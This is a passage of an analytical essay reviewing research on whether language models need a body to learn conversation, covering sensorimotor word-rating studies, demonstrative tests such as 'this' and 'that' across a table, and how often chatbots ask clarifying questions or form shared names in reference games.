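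Birhane and McGann name three features of human language use that language models lack. The speaker has a body, participates with others in that each utterance is incomplete until somebody else takes it up, and is in a precarious situation because something is always at risk. They illustrate this with "algospeak", substitute words for getting past automatic filters on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". People invent these words because they badly want to keep talking about a subject, and others understand because they share the same concerns. Birhane and McGann accept that a model might swap words if prompted, but it has no need of its own to do so.

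They are surely right that the data are incomplete. Neither Mara nor Joe mentioned which way the bracket was leaning, so no collection of their words could include it. But incompleteness can't be the whole problem, because children also hear only a small and rather random part of a language and generalise from it. The missing part would have to be something that a learner couldn't work out from the rest.

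Birhane and McGann argue that engineers are wrong to treat text as the simple case of language. They anticipate another reply, that engineers often begin with a simple case and add complications later, so they could start with text and end with real-time conversation with a full body. But they think the simplest real use of language is more like an adult playing with a baby who can't talk yet, which is crude but already involves two bodies and two participants.

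This may well be right about how human language works, but it doesn't show that the engineers' route can't produce a program that converses well. Birhane and McGann compare language models to an Airbus, from which we learn nothing important about how hummingbirds fly, but an Airbus does fly. They also allow that somebody may build artificial linguistic agents one day. Their main conclusion is about agency, and a program might lack agency and still pass Joe the right bracket.

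### Learning by eavesdropping

*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) uses a short dialogue to show how much a reply depends on what one particular person heard and already knew. Bob asks Alice what she is looking at, and she says that magpies are building a nest outside. Most people would expect Bob to say something like "Awesome!", but he asks, "Building what?" A model that learns from recorded dialogues is like an overhearer, who listens to a conversation without any right or duty to join in. The recording shows that Bob asked, but not how unsure he was or what would have happened if he had kept quiet.

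People also find it harder to follow a conversation from this position. Madureira and Schlangen cite research by Eshghi and Healey in which overhearers understood less than participants, including participants who weren't being spoken to. The speakers had fitted their words to each other's knowledge and checked that they were understood, but hadn't done this for the overhearers.

In a small pilot study, Madureira and Schlangen tested how well overhearers can tell when somebody will ask for clarification. They used records of a game in which one player describes a clip-art picture and the other, who can't see it, tries to rebuild it. Three people read the dialogue up to each of 90 points, looked at the half-built picture, and decided what they would do next. The original player had asked for clarification at half of these points. One of the three would have asked at 36% of them and another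 at 85%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the three was 0.10, and it was 0.02 when the researchers counted the original player as a fourth.

The researchers also measured how well each person's choices matched the original player's, using F1, which penalises both missed and unnecessary questions and has a maximum of 1. People averaged 0.51, while the best models had reached 0.41 on a similar task. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because clarification requests made up only about 11% of the original player's utterances in the full data, compared with half of the points in the pilot. The human average was also lower than the 0.67 that a person would have got by asking every time.

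The overhearers may have lacked information that the player had, or asking may often have been optional, with the game going just as well either way. The three overhearers had the same information and still barely agreed with one another, so it is likely that individuals differ in when they choose to ask. In either case, copying one person's recorded choices is a poor way to learn when to ask. A useful program may not need to copy them, though, and Madureira and Schlangen accept that an interface can work well without behaving like a human.

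One proposed solution is to let the model take part in conversations. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and learns from the result, so the model could learn what happens when it doesn't ask a question. This requires a partner, and a simulated partner must already be good at conversation, which is rather circular.

However, a partner doesn't have to be in the same room, so this argument doesn't imply that a model needs a body. The argument also applies to recordings as much as to text. A model that had watched a million hours of people putting up shelves would have seen all the pointing and nodding, but only as an overhearer.

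### From missing signals to a missing body

It is easy to combine these arguments into a single line of reasoning that starts with text and ends with bodies:

1. Face-to-face conversation depends on certain signals, such as a pointing finger, a silence or the stress on a word.
2. Text lacks these signals.
3. So text is not enough for learning face-to-face conversation.
4. A model can learn to use these signals only by having a body.
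5. So a model needs a body to learn face-to-face conversation.

The first premise is true if it means that people need some of these signals. They don't need all of them, since blind people converse without seeing anyone point. The second premise is true of ordinary transcripts, but novels and textbooks describe the signals without containing them.

This means step 3 doesn't follow from the premises alone. A model might read that a long silence after a request often means "no", and then need only a microphone and a clock to apply that knowledge. Pointing is harder to learn from written descriptions, because any useful description already names the target. Step 3 is probably right about pointing and split-second timing, but it needs testing.

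Steps 1 to 3 are about what text leaves out. Under premise 4, a model could learn this from only one source. If a model could learn the signals from video, from a live camera and microphone, or from a partner on a telephone line, premise 4 would be false, even if steps 1 to 3 were true. The strong claim therefore depends on premise 4, and more evidence that text is inadequate would not support that premise.

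Harnad comes closest to arguing that language depends on having a body. The 2025 dialogue requires a robot that can deal with objects as people do, and it emphasises learning by trial and error. But the robot mostly learns to recognise kinds of things this way, and a program with a camera could also get feedback on whether it had named something correctly. Harnad mentions Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear and learned language through her remaining senses. Because she had a body, her case can't show whether language depends on one, only that it doesn't depend on sight or hearing.

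The philosopher John Searle's argument doesn't support premise 4 either. Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rulebook, without understanding a word of them. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, on this view, adding cameras and microphones would bring in "just more Chinese". The readings from a robot's joints would presumably be more Chinese too, so a body would be no better than a camera. Harnad disagrees with Searle on this point, arguing that a person can carry out a program's steps by hand but can't become a robot's sensors and motors in the same way.

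Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an imaginary case that challenges premise 4 further. Millions of people have an implant from birth, the "sensorigraph", that records everything they see, hear and do. A model learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings, much as a language model predicts the next word. It has no body, but it has learned from first-person recordings how speech goes together with sights and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the case to argue that rich sensory data don't by themselves connect a model to the world, though they imagine that this one would talk more convincingly than a language model. Anyone who accepts premise 4 has to say that this model still couldn't learn to help with the shelf.

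A thought experiment can't prove that a model trained on text could learn face-to-face language, and such a model would overhear millions of lives without taking part in them. Evidence for premise 4 would have to come from learners that received the same language, signals and corrections, and differed only in whether they had a body. Even simpler comparisons are difficult. Pavlick's group compared models trained on cooking videos with and without this kind of grounding and found no difference, but Pavlick doesn't count the result as evidence because the group may have combined the words and pictures badly.

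### Five things a body might supply

Premise 4 is easier to judge if we break down "having a body" into the things a body might contribute. There are at least five.

1. **A view of the shared scene.** A camera in the room can supply this, and recorded video can supply examples to learn from. A body can also walk round the shelf to look at the back, but so can a person wearing the camera. What a camera lacks is a gaze that others can easily follow. Mara can tell what Joe has noticed by looking at his eyes, and she would have to guess what a webcam had picked up.

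2. **Timing.** Recordings of conversation preserve the gaps and overlaps to within a few milliseconds, and a full-duplex model can practise with a microphone and a loudspeaker. People on the telephone take turns quickly without seeing each other at all. A body seems necessary only for timing its own movements, such as letting go of a bracket when the other person has hold of it.

3. **Means of expression.** A loudspeaker provides a voice, and an on-screen character can nod or raise its eyebrows. Even pointing doesn't strictly need a finger, since a beam of light could pick out a bracket on the floor. Handing over the bracket does need machinery in the room. But that is a requirement for taking part, and a model might learn what handing something over means long before it had a hand.

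4. **Consequences of acting.** A simulator can show a program what happens when it drops something, although it includes only the consequences that its designers thought of. Words have consequences too. If a program says "the left one" and sees through its camera that Joe has picked up the wrong bracket, it has found out what its own words did, without having any limbs. The risks that Birhane and McGann have in mind, which come from being a living thing that can go hungry or get hurt, are much harder to replace. An ordinary robot doesn't face them either, so giving a model a robot body wouldn't supply them.

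5. **Corrections from a partner.** These can arrive by voice or by keyboard. They require somebody who notices the mistake and a program that can learn from being told, and a body guarantees neither. A robot that had learned only from stored recordings would have a body and no corrections.

Someone who thinks a model needs a body could object that this list separates things that belong together. Mara says "Not that one" while Joe's hand is moving, and her words correct the movement he is making at that moment. A model that got its scenes from videos, its consequences from a simulator and its corrections from a keyboard might never learn how they fit together. This is a good reason to expect a robot to learn more easily, but it doesn't establish the "only" in premise 4, because a camera and a loudspeaker next to the shelf could also provide scenes, consequences and corrections together. For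 example, the program could say "the left one", Joe could reach for a bracket, and Mara could tell them both that it's the other one.

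## How much have language models learned about bodies and places from text?

Researchers can measure what a language model has learned without settling whether its words refer to anything. They can ask it how strongly people experience a flower through smell, or which plate is empty after someone at a table says "Eat that one", and compare its answers with people's.

### How strongly do people smell a flower?

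Psychologists have collected large sets of ratings, called norms, of how people experience the things words stand for. For the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words. They rated from 0 to 5 how much they experience each thing through each of six senses, including interoception (sensations inside the body), and by moving each of five parts of the body, such as the hand and arm. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words on features such as how pleasant or exciting something is and how easy it is to picture.

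Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave four language models the same rating task. They used seven features from Glasgow and all eleven from Lancaster, and limited the Lancaster ratings to the 4,442 words in both sets. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also trained on images. The models got nearly the same instructions as people. But asking how much a model experienced something kept producing the reply that it had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. The test therefore measures the models' knowledge of human bodies.

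The table shows some of the results for the OpenAI models, mostly from *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means that the model put the words in the same order as people did on average, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
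| How good or bad the thing is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy it is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it by moving a foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the seven Glasgow features | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the eleven sensory and motor features | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Because people disagree with each other, Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. GPT-4 showed no sign of lower agreement on any of the seven Glasgow features, on four of the six senses, or on two of the five body parts. The other three models showed lower agreement on every sense and every body part. The comparison may slightly favor the models, because ratings close to the average tend to match any one person's ratings better than another person's do.

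The models generally did worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that writers may seldom mention which body parts people use, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on actually moving. If the first explanation is right, video might supply the missing information. Only the second would support the claim that a model needs a body, and we can't tell from the ratings which is right.

### Do pictures help?

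GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that are closely tied to sight in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to picture. The strength of this tie explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between features, compared with about 26% for the two Google models. Ratings for touch improved too, perhaps because people can often see how something would feel.

This is fairly weak evidence that models need more than text, because OpenAI and Google changed much more than the images between one model and the next and haven't published the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which works only with text, performs about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini can take in images, but a later study found a correlation of −0.08 between its ratings for sight and people's. In that study, the model rated one word at a time instead of a list, which may have affected the result.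 Either way, learning from images doesn't seem to be necessary for good ratings, or enough to guarantee them.

### Getting a model to use what it has learned

The later study, *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026), mainly examined whether a little extra training could close the gap. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. They measured how well the model reproduced which words people experience in similar ways. For example, pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta should be closer to noodles because of how it looks and tastes. The match with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

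Wu and colleagues trained another copy on Dutch ratings, which covered only the six senses. It improved on English words too, reaching 0.58. Its match with people's ratings of movement rose from 0.11 to 0.35, although it was trained on no movement ratings.

The extra training can't have taught the model how the things named by the 1,572 new words smell or feel, because those words weren't in the training data. The model must already have had much of this information, and learned to express it as a number from 0 to 5. Wu and colleagues describe the result as more "embodied", but a third copy, which they trained on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception, did no better than the original model on five of the eleven features. If extra training had given the model a better general understanding of bodies, the format of the questions shouldn't have mattered so much.

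Newer models have the same trouble using what they know. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models rated nouns on 14 scales, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, not far below the estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. The models were still weakest on the senses.

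Chlapanis and colleagues then gave the models abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into types, such as feelings or things people can see and do, and compared how often each type came up for each word with the pattern in people's answers. No model's agreement with people exceeded 0.38, whereas two groups of people would agree at about 0.97. The models gave too many words linked to the noun only through language, and too few emotions and inner states. Larger models gave better ratings but not better lists. Ratings may therefore overstate what a model will draw on in conversation, where people rarely ask for them.

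Rating words in isolation also hides how much their meaning depends on context. For example, a wooden table and a data table have little in common to look at or touch. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, collected ratings of 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, and found that ratings of words in isolation mostly reflect the more common meaning. GPT-4's ratings in context matched people's "reasonably well". People agreed less with each other about movement (an average correlation of about 0.5) than about the senses (about 0.64). This probably accounts for a little of the models' low scores on movement, but not all, since Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people.

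### What blind people learn from words

People who have been blind from birth know a great deal about sight, and they must have learned much of it from language. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, a 2025 paper on children born deaf or blind, describes an experiment by Bedny and colleagues in which blind and sighted adults judged how similar words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are. The two groups' judgements were almost indistinguishable. Blind children also use "look", "see" and the names of colours appropriately.

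In 1951, the psychologist Cutsforth argued that blind children used visual words without any experience behind them, and that this "verbalism" made their thinking less clear. Later research weakened this claim, according to *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*, a 2012 study of blind and sighted adults. For example, Nolan found no difference between blind and sighted children in a word-association test.

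Blind people's brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they can't perceive, and "freedom", which nobody can, so they don't seem to treat visual words as simply abstract. But their brains also respond differently to "rainbow" and "rain", which they can feel and hear. Language can apparently give someone a rich idea of a rainbow, though not quite the same idea that experience would give. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) treat it as an open question how much sensory experience language already contains, but the evidence from blind people suggests that it contains a lot.

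This is good evidence that a person can learn about a sense without having it, but much weaker evidence about language models, which lack every sense. A blind child can feel the shape of a bracket, hear where a voice is coming from, and ask somebody what "sparkle" means. The child also learns from far less language than a model does. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years.

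### "This" and "that" across a table

Knowing how a flower smells does little to help a model work out which bracket Mara wants. Demonstratives are more relevant to that problem. These are words such as "this" and "that", whose reference depends on where the speakers are and what they are attending to. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) tested demonstratives on 160 native speakers of English, 160 native speakers of Chinese and five language models from 2025 in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* Each person answered 20 questions, for a total of 6,400 answers.

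In one item, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit on it, and the reader takes the role of Ava. Ava says, "Eat that plate of fruit", and somebody does. The reader then chooses one or more answers for where there is still fruit: near Ava, near Irie, in the middle, or all of the above.

"That" normally means something away from the speaker, so if Ava says "that plate", she probably means the one near Irie, which leaves the fruit near Ava and in the middle. If Ava says "this plate", she means her own, which leaves the fruit near Irie and in the middle. When Irie speaks, the reader has to work from Irie's end of the table, so "this" means the plate near Irie. "All of the above" can't be right in any version, because somebody has just eaten one of the three.

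The table shows how often people and GPT-5.1 gave the answer that follows from this reasoning when the request contained only "this" or "that".

| Request | Where fruit is left | English speakers | Chinese speakers | GPT-5.1 in English | GPT-5.1 in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava (the reader) says "this" | Near Irie, middle | 76.5% | 84.5% | 72% | 80% |
| Ava (the reader) says "that" | Near Ava, middle | 81.5% | 52% | 30% | 24% |
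| Irie says "this" | Near Ava, middle | 62.5% | 86% | 60% | 70% |
| Irie says "that" | Near Irie, middle | 64% | 53% | 30% | 48% |

The paper's discussion swaps the two main answers for Ava's "that", so 81.5% of English speakers appear to have chosen the opposite of what they did. The tabulated results must be correct, because they fit the item and agree with the paper's own measure of consistency. When Ava said "this", 153 English answers left the fruit near Irie and in the middle, and 35 left the fruit near Ava and in the middle. When she said "that", the numbers were 37 and 163. If changing the word had exactly reversed people's choices, 153 would have matched 163 and 35 would have matched 37. To measure consistency, Wang and colleagues add the two differences and divide by the sum of all four counts, which gives 12/388, or 0.03, where 0 would be a perfect reversal.

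The same calculation for Chinese gives 0.35, because Chinese speakers were almost evenly split over what "that" meant. But Chinese speakers were very good at switching to Irie's point of view, while about a third of English answers treated Irie's words as if Ava had said them. Wang and colleagues therefore don't count any answer as correct, and test only whether the models answer as people do.

Mostly they didn't. The next table shows how often each chose "all of the above" in the same four versions.

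| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0–1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20–46% | 18–46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–52% | 30–76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36–58% | 18–48% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40–56% | 48–68% |
| Qwen3 Max | 76–84% | 54–74% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't understand the contrast between "this" and "that". This is plausible for Qwen3 Max, which never gave the expected answer to Ava's "that" in either language, but much less convincing for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whenever either of them named the middle plate and one other, the other plate was the correct one, in both languages and in all four versions. English speakers named the wrong one between 17.5% and 37% of the time. These two models seem to distinguish which way "this" and "that" point, but they often don't give a definite answer.

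The models' answer "all of the above" may have meant that fruit could be left in any of the three places. "That plate" is ambiguous, since the middle plate is also some way from Ava. Every model chose "all of the above" more often on average for "that" than for "this", though for some the difference was small. Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a model which falls back on a safe answer, even an impossible one, isn't treating the options as people do. That is fair, but falling back on a safe answer is a different failing from not understanding the words.

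The models did better when the request also specified whose plate it was, which somebody in the room could see without being told. When Ava asked for "that" item "of yours", Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the expected answer 80% of the time in English, up from 34% with "that" alone. People improved from 81.5% to 89.5%.

Wang and colleagues also find that the models don't differ between English and Chinese in the way people do, and suggest that they reason in an English way in both. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly did vary by language, though not as people do. It gave the expected answer to Ava's "this" 48% of the time in English and never in Chinese.

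### How far to trust the result

The reply format may have encouraged models to choose "all of the above". The instructions included the template "The answer is: 1, 2, 3, 4", which a model could easily take as a suggestion to list every option. In a pilot with 20 of the questions in English, GPT-5.1 chose "all of the above" between 43% and 68% of the time depending on the wording, and most often with this template. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it least often with this template, only 7% of the time, so the template can't be the whole explanation. But Gemini's rate in the main English test was at least 36%, which suggests that these figures aren't very stable.

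The scenes were also only descriptions. Nobody in them points or looks at a plate, although people who say "that one" across a table usually point or look at what they mean. This makes the test a reasonable measure of what a model has learned from text, but a poor reproduction of how people talk at a real meal. The five models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

The closest follow-up, *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026), uses pictures instead of descriptions. It tested four open multimodal models on computer-generated images of a desk with a disk on it, 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 metres away. The models had to describe the disk in a phrase such as "this red circle". People say "this" less and "that" more as the disk gets further away, but the models' choices changed too little with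 distance. The models almost never used the Japanese or Korean word for distant things, though the largest model did in Japanese.

This doesn't show that the best models of 2026 would fail. Watanabe and colleagues left out closed models because they needed the probability of each word, and the largest model they tested has 32 billion parameters. Some models could hardly read the pictures. When Gemma 3 4B answered in Japanese, it got the colour and shape right in only 12 of the 60 images, and the researchers could use only those 12. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) reports that words like these are hard for people too, though even harder for multimodal models.

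### Knowing about a table and sitting at one

These tests measure knowledge about bodies and places, which is useful in a conversation but different from the ability to take part in one. A person who has never been able to smell, for example, might do badly at rating flowers and still be very good at conversation. And since none of the models had a body, the results can't show what a body would add.

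In Wang and colleagues' test, English speakers chose the wrong end of the table in about a third of their answers to Irie's requests. They don't make this mistake as often at a real table, where they would see where Irie was looking, or reach for a plate and notice her reaction. If they were still unsure, they would ask "This one?", which was not among the test's four options.

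## Do language models check that they have been understood?

Joe checked that he had understood Mara by asking "This?", and a chatbot can do much the same by typing "Do you mean the curved one?" Researchers can therefore look for conversational grounding in ordinary chat, which requires no camera or body. Some count the messages that people and models use to check understanding. Others examine whether two partners who repeatedly discuss the same objects settle on short names for them, as Mara and Joe did with "banana".

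### What counts as checking

Researchers use the term "grounding acts" for messages that do this. The table shows the four that matter most here, using the example of a user who asks a chatbot, "How do I fix the bracket to my wall?"

| Act | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | "Do you mean the curved bracket?" | Checks what the user meant |
| Following up | "What is the wall made of?" | Treats the message as understood and asks for more |
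| Acknowledging | "I see." | Signals understanding |
| Repairing | "No, I meant the curved one." | Corrects a misunderstanding, here by the user after a wrong answer |

Clarifying questions and follow-up questions are easy to confuse. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) separates them by putting "O.K." in front of the question, a test from the computational linguists Benotti and Blackburn. "O.K. What is the wall made of?" sounds natural, so it's a follow-up question. "O.K. Do you mean the curved bracket?" sounds odd because "O.K." implies that the speaker has understood, so it's a clarifying question.

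The researchers first labelled each message in a sample of the transcript by hand with one main act, and settled their disagreements. They then wrote instructions for GPT-4 to label the rest, and compared its labels with their own. GPT-4 was poor at spotting clarifications without examples (an F1 of 0.40), but a few labelled examples raised its F1 to 0.85.

### The first comparison with people

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 typed conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write the next message, so the model and the person were replying to the same thing. The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each act.

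| | Emotional support | English lessons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following up: people | 27.9 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| Following up: GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| Acknowledging: people | 12.9 | 16.6 | 6.1 |
| Acknowledging: GPT-3.5 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Clarifying: people | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Clarifying: GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The researchers put the average gap at 77.5%, but it varies a lot. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did. The count of acknowledgements also understates how often chatbots acknowledge what people say, because it includes only messages that do nothing else, and a chatbot that says it understands will usually go on to give advice in the same message.

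They also measured whether the model's acts came at the same points as people's (1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In the emotional support conversations, GPT-3.5 scored 0.12 for follow-ups, 0.03 for acknowledgements and 0 for clarifications. Two people averaged about 0.38, which isn't close agreement but is much higher than the model's agreement with people.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions made it ask too many. Follow-up questions rose to 42% of its messages, 1.5 times the rate for the human supporters. Its agreement with the supporters on where to ask them doubled to 0.26, but agreement on where to ask for clarification fell slightly below chance.

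### What chat logs show

GPT-3.5 played a therapist or a teacher in these tests, which is not how most people use a chatbot. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of real use from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. It compared these with conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant.

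They report that users clarified three times as often as the models (6% of turns against 2%) and followed up about 16 times as often. But these figures compare people in the user's role with models in the assistant's role. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so on this evidence the models didn't clarify less than a human assistant would.

The difference in follow-ups is more robust, because users in MultiWOZ followed up only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. They seem to cover several possible meanings at once instead of asking which one is right. Users corrected or reworded themselves in about 23% of their turns with a model and about 7% with a person. The tasks differed across the three collections,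 so some of this difference may come from what people were asking for.

The models acknowledged too little in the first study, but here they acknowledged too much. The definition of an acknowledgement had changed to include repeating part of a request, as in "I can help you write a story". A model can easily produce that sentence without having understood what kind of story the user wants.

Early misunderstandings predict later ones. In WildChat, the chance that a user would have to correct or reword something was 12% at first, but 30% if they had just done so. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. This doesn't prove that the first misunderstanding caused the second, since a difficult request or a fussy user would produce the same pattern. Some people gave up and started again. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording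 a request from the previous half hour.

### A test of when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues also used WildChat to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages from users. Some need a clarifying question, some need a follow-up, and about a quarter need neither. A model that never asked anything would therefore score about 25%, and the models tested scored close to that. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, both scored 25%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27%. On average, the seven models correctly handled 96% of the messages that needed neither, but only 2% of the others.

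The scores depend on how the test identifies messages that need a question. The researchers trained a model to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the user's next message would correct the assistant, clarify something or follow up. Its predictions were only a little better than guessing (0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5), although the test includes only messages for which the model's prediction was both confident and right. Some of these obviously need a question, such as "I need to remove a heart". The test also treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but a list of common causes seems a good reply. A doctor might ask "Have you had a fall?", but that passes the "O.K." test, so it could count as a follow-up and score nothing.

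Researchers can be sure of the right answer more easily when they create the problem themselves. *Pardon?* (2026) does this for models that take speech as input, by masking part of a recording and asking a question about it. The model should detect the gap and ask about the missing part if it is essential, but asking counts as a failure if it is not.

### Do models settle on short names?

Another sign of common ground is that partners need fewer words over time, which counting questions does not measure. Psychologists study this shortening with repeated reference games, in which one player describes the same pictures over several rounds so that the other can pick each one out from a set. Two people might start with a long description of a figure and end up calling it "the dancer".

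Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five multimodal models in a six-round game with four similar photographs. Without special instructions, none became more efficient. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, while the two smaller models mostly repeated themselves. When the researchers told the models to shorten their messages, the three stronger ones did, but they kept introducing new words, so the listener had to work out the description again. They behaved like people only when the instructions also told them to reuse words from earlier messages and then keep using the resulting description. GPT-4 was much better as a listener, and improved over the game almost as people do.

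A model can also win this kind of game without adapting to anybody. *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding* (Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues, 2024) reports how models played three games with pictures. The best model, Claude 3.5, scored about 81 out of 100 overall, and the best open model scored 37. In one game, a player had to describe one of three pictures so that a partner could identify it. The GPT-4 models described photographs in such detail that the partner could easily identify the right one, rather than mentioning what set it apart, as the researchers had expected good players to do. The same models did badly with arrangements of abstract puzzle pieces. In another game, two players had to find out whether they had the same picture. A program told them when to ask each other questions, so their success doesn't show that they would have asked without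 being told.

Three experiments from 2026 used newer models and mostly confirm the gap. The first, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), had pairs take turns describing ten abstract figures over five rounds. Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% correct while cutting their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5s improved even more, from 56% to 99%, but only cut their descriptions from 58 words to 56. Pairs of one person and one GPT-5 got only about 70% right in the last round. The model tended to describe shapes and angles, whereas people preferred comparisons such as "the ice skater".

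Telling GPT-5 to be brief and use comparisons made its messages as short as people's, and 59% of its partners then thought it was human. But pairs of a person and GPT-5 still made more mistakes than pairs of people, so wordiness wasn't the only problem.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, let partners type freely while one helped the other put pictures of 12 baskets in order. Over four rounds, accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% for pairs of people and fell from 92% to 77% for pairs of GPT-5.2s. The GPT-5.2 pairs also used about three times as many words as people in the first round. The instructions suggested confirming when necessary, but the models confirmed almost everything, often by repeating the whole description where a person would type "got it". Some people partnered with GPT-5.2 asked it for clarification at first,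 then apparently gave up when asking didn't help.

These two experiments gave different results on whether pairs of models get better at the game. Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to keep its replies fast. In a few extra games with reasoning turned on, pairs of models still got 92 to 100% right in the last round. They say this shows no sign of common ground because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but it had hardly any room to rise. The fall in accuracy may therefore be due to the settings, while the wordiness appears in both experiments.

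Two models that use the same words may not have agreed on anything. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 45 pairs of GPT-5s with 42 pairs of people. The models used about 129 words per figure, compared with 21 for people. The researchers also made false pairs by matching what a player in one game said about a figure with what a player in another game said about it. People in the false pairs shared much less wording than real partners did, because each real pair had invented its own names. With GPT-5, the false pairs shared about as much wording as the real ones, because the models were copies of the same model and chose the same words. The pairs in Jones and colleagues' experiment may still have learned something from being told which answers were right, but shared wording is poor evidence of it.

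### What causes the gap?

Lacking a body during the conversation can't explain these results, because the people who gave emotional support were also typing, as were the people sorting baskets, who could see neither each other nor each other's screens. Someone who thinks a model needs a body could reply that these people had learned to check understanding in face-to-face conversation long before they typed to anyone. The counts can't rule this out, but if learning these skills required a body, no training on text or pictures should be able to teach them.

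**Preference training.** To make a chatbot more helpful, developers often train it on pairs of replies to favour the higher-rated one. Raters usually judge a single reply, so an answer looks better than a question, even if the question would have led to a better answer later. In the 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. Training on example conversations didn't clearly affect how well its grounding acts matched people's, but preference training made the match steadily worse for all three. In the preference data, 13.8% of the favoured replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

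This is good evidence that preference training does harm, but it doesn't explain the whole problem. Mistral's follow-ups fell from 20% to 16% of its messages, but its acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. The training mainly changed where the acts occurred rather than how many there were. In another set of models, trained on people's own preferences, the number of grounding acts fell by 7 to 12%. Even before preference training, Mistral clarified in only about 0.5% of its messages, compared with 3% for people, so something else must explain that gap.

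**Training data.** As in the overhearer argument, a recorded conversation shows that somebody asked a question but not the doubt that made them ask. The assistant also rarely asks questions in the example conversations used to train chatbots. It does so in only 12% of those used for Mistral.

Still, text contains some of what models need. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, searched 2,000 television scripts for places where characters mention something again in fewer words. They trained two small models to prefer the full version on first mention and the shorter one later, then tested them on an unfamiliar game that involved describing everyday objects without naming them. Over the game, one model's messages became 26% shorter and the other's 14%, and the model acting as listener became more accurate. People still did better,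 reaching 17 characters per message compared with 31 for the better model. However, the researchers had excluded about a third of the human players, who seemed to think they had to change their descriptions every time.

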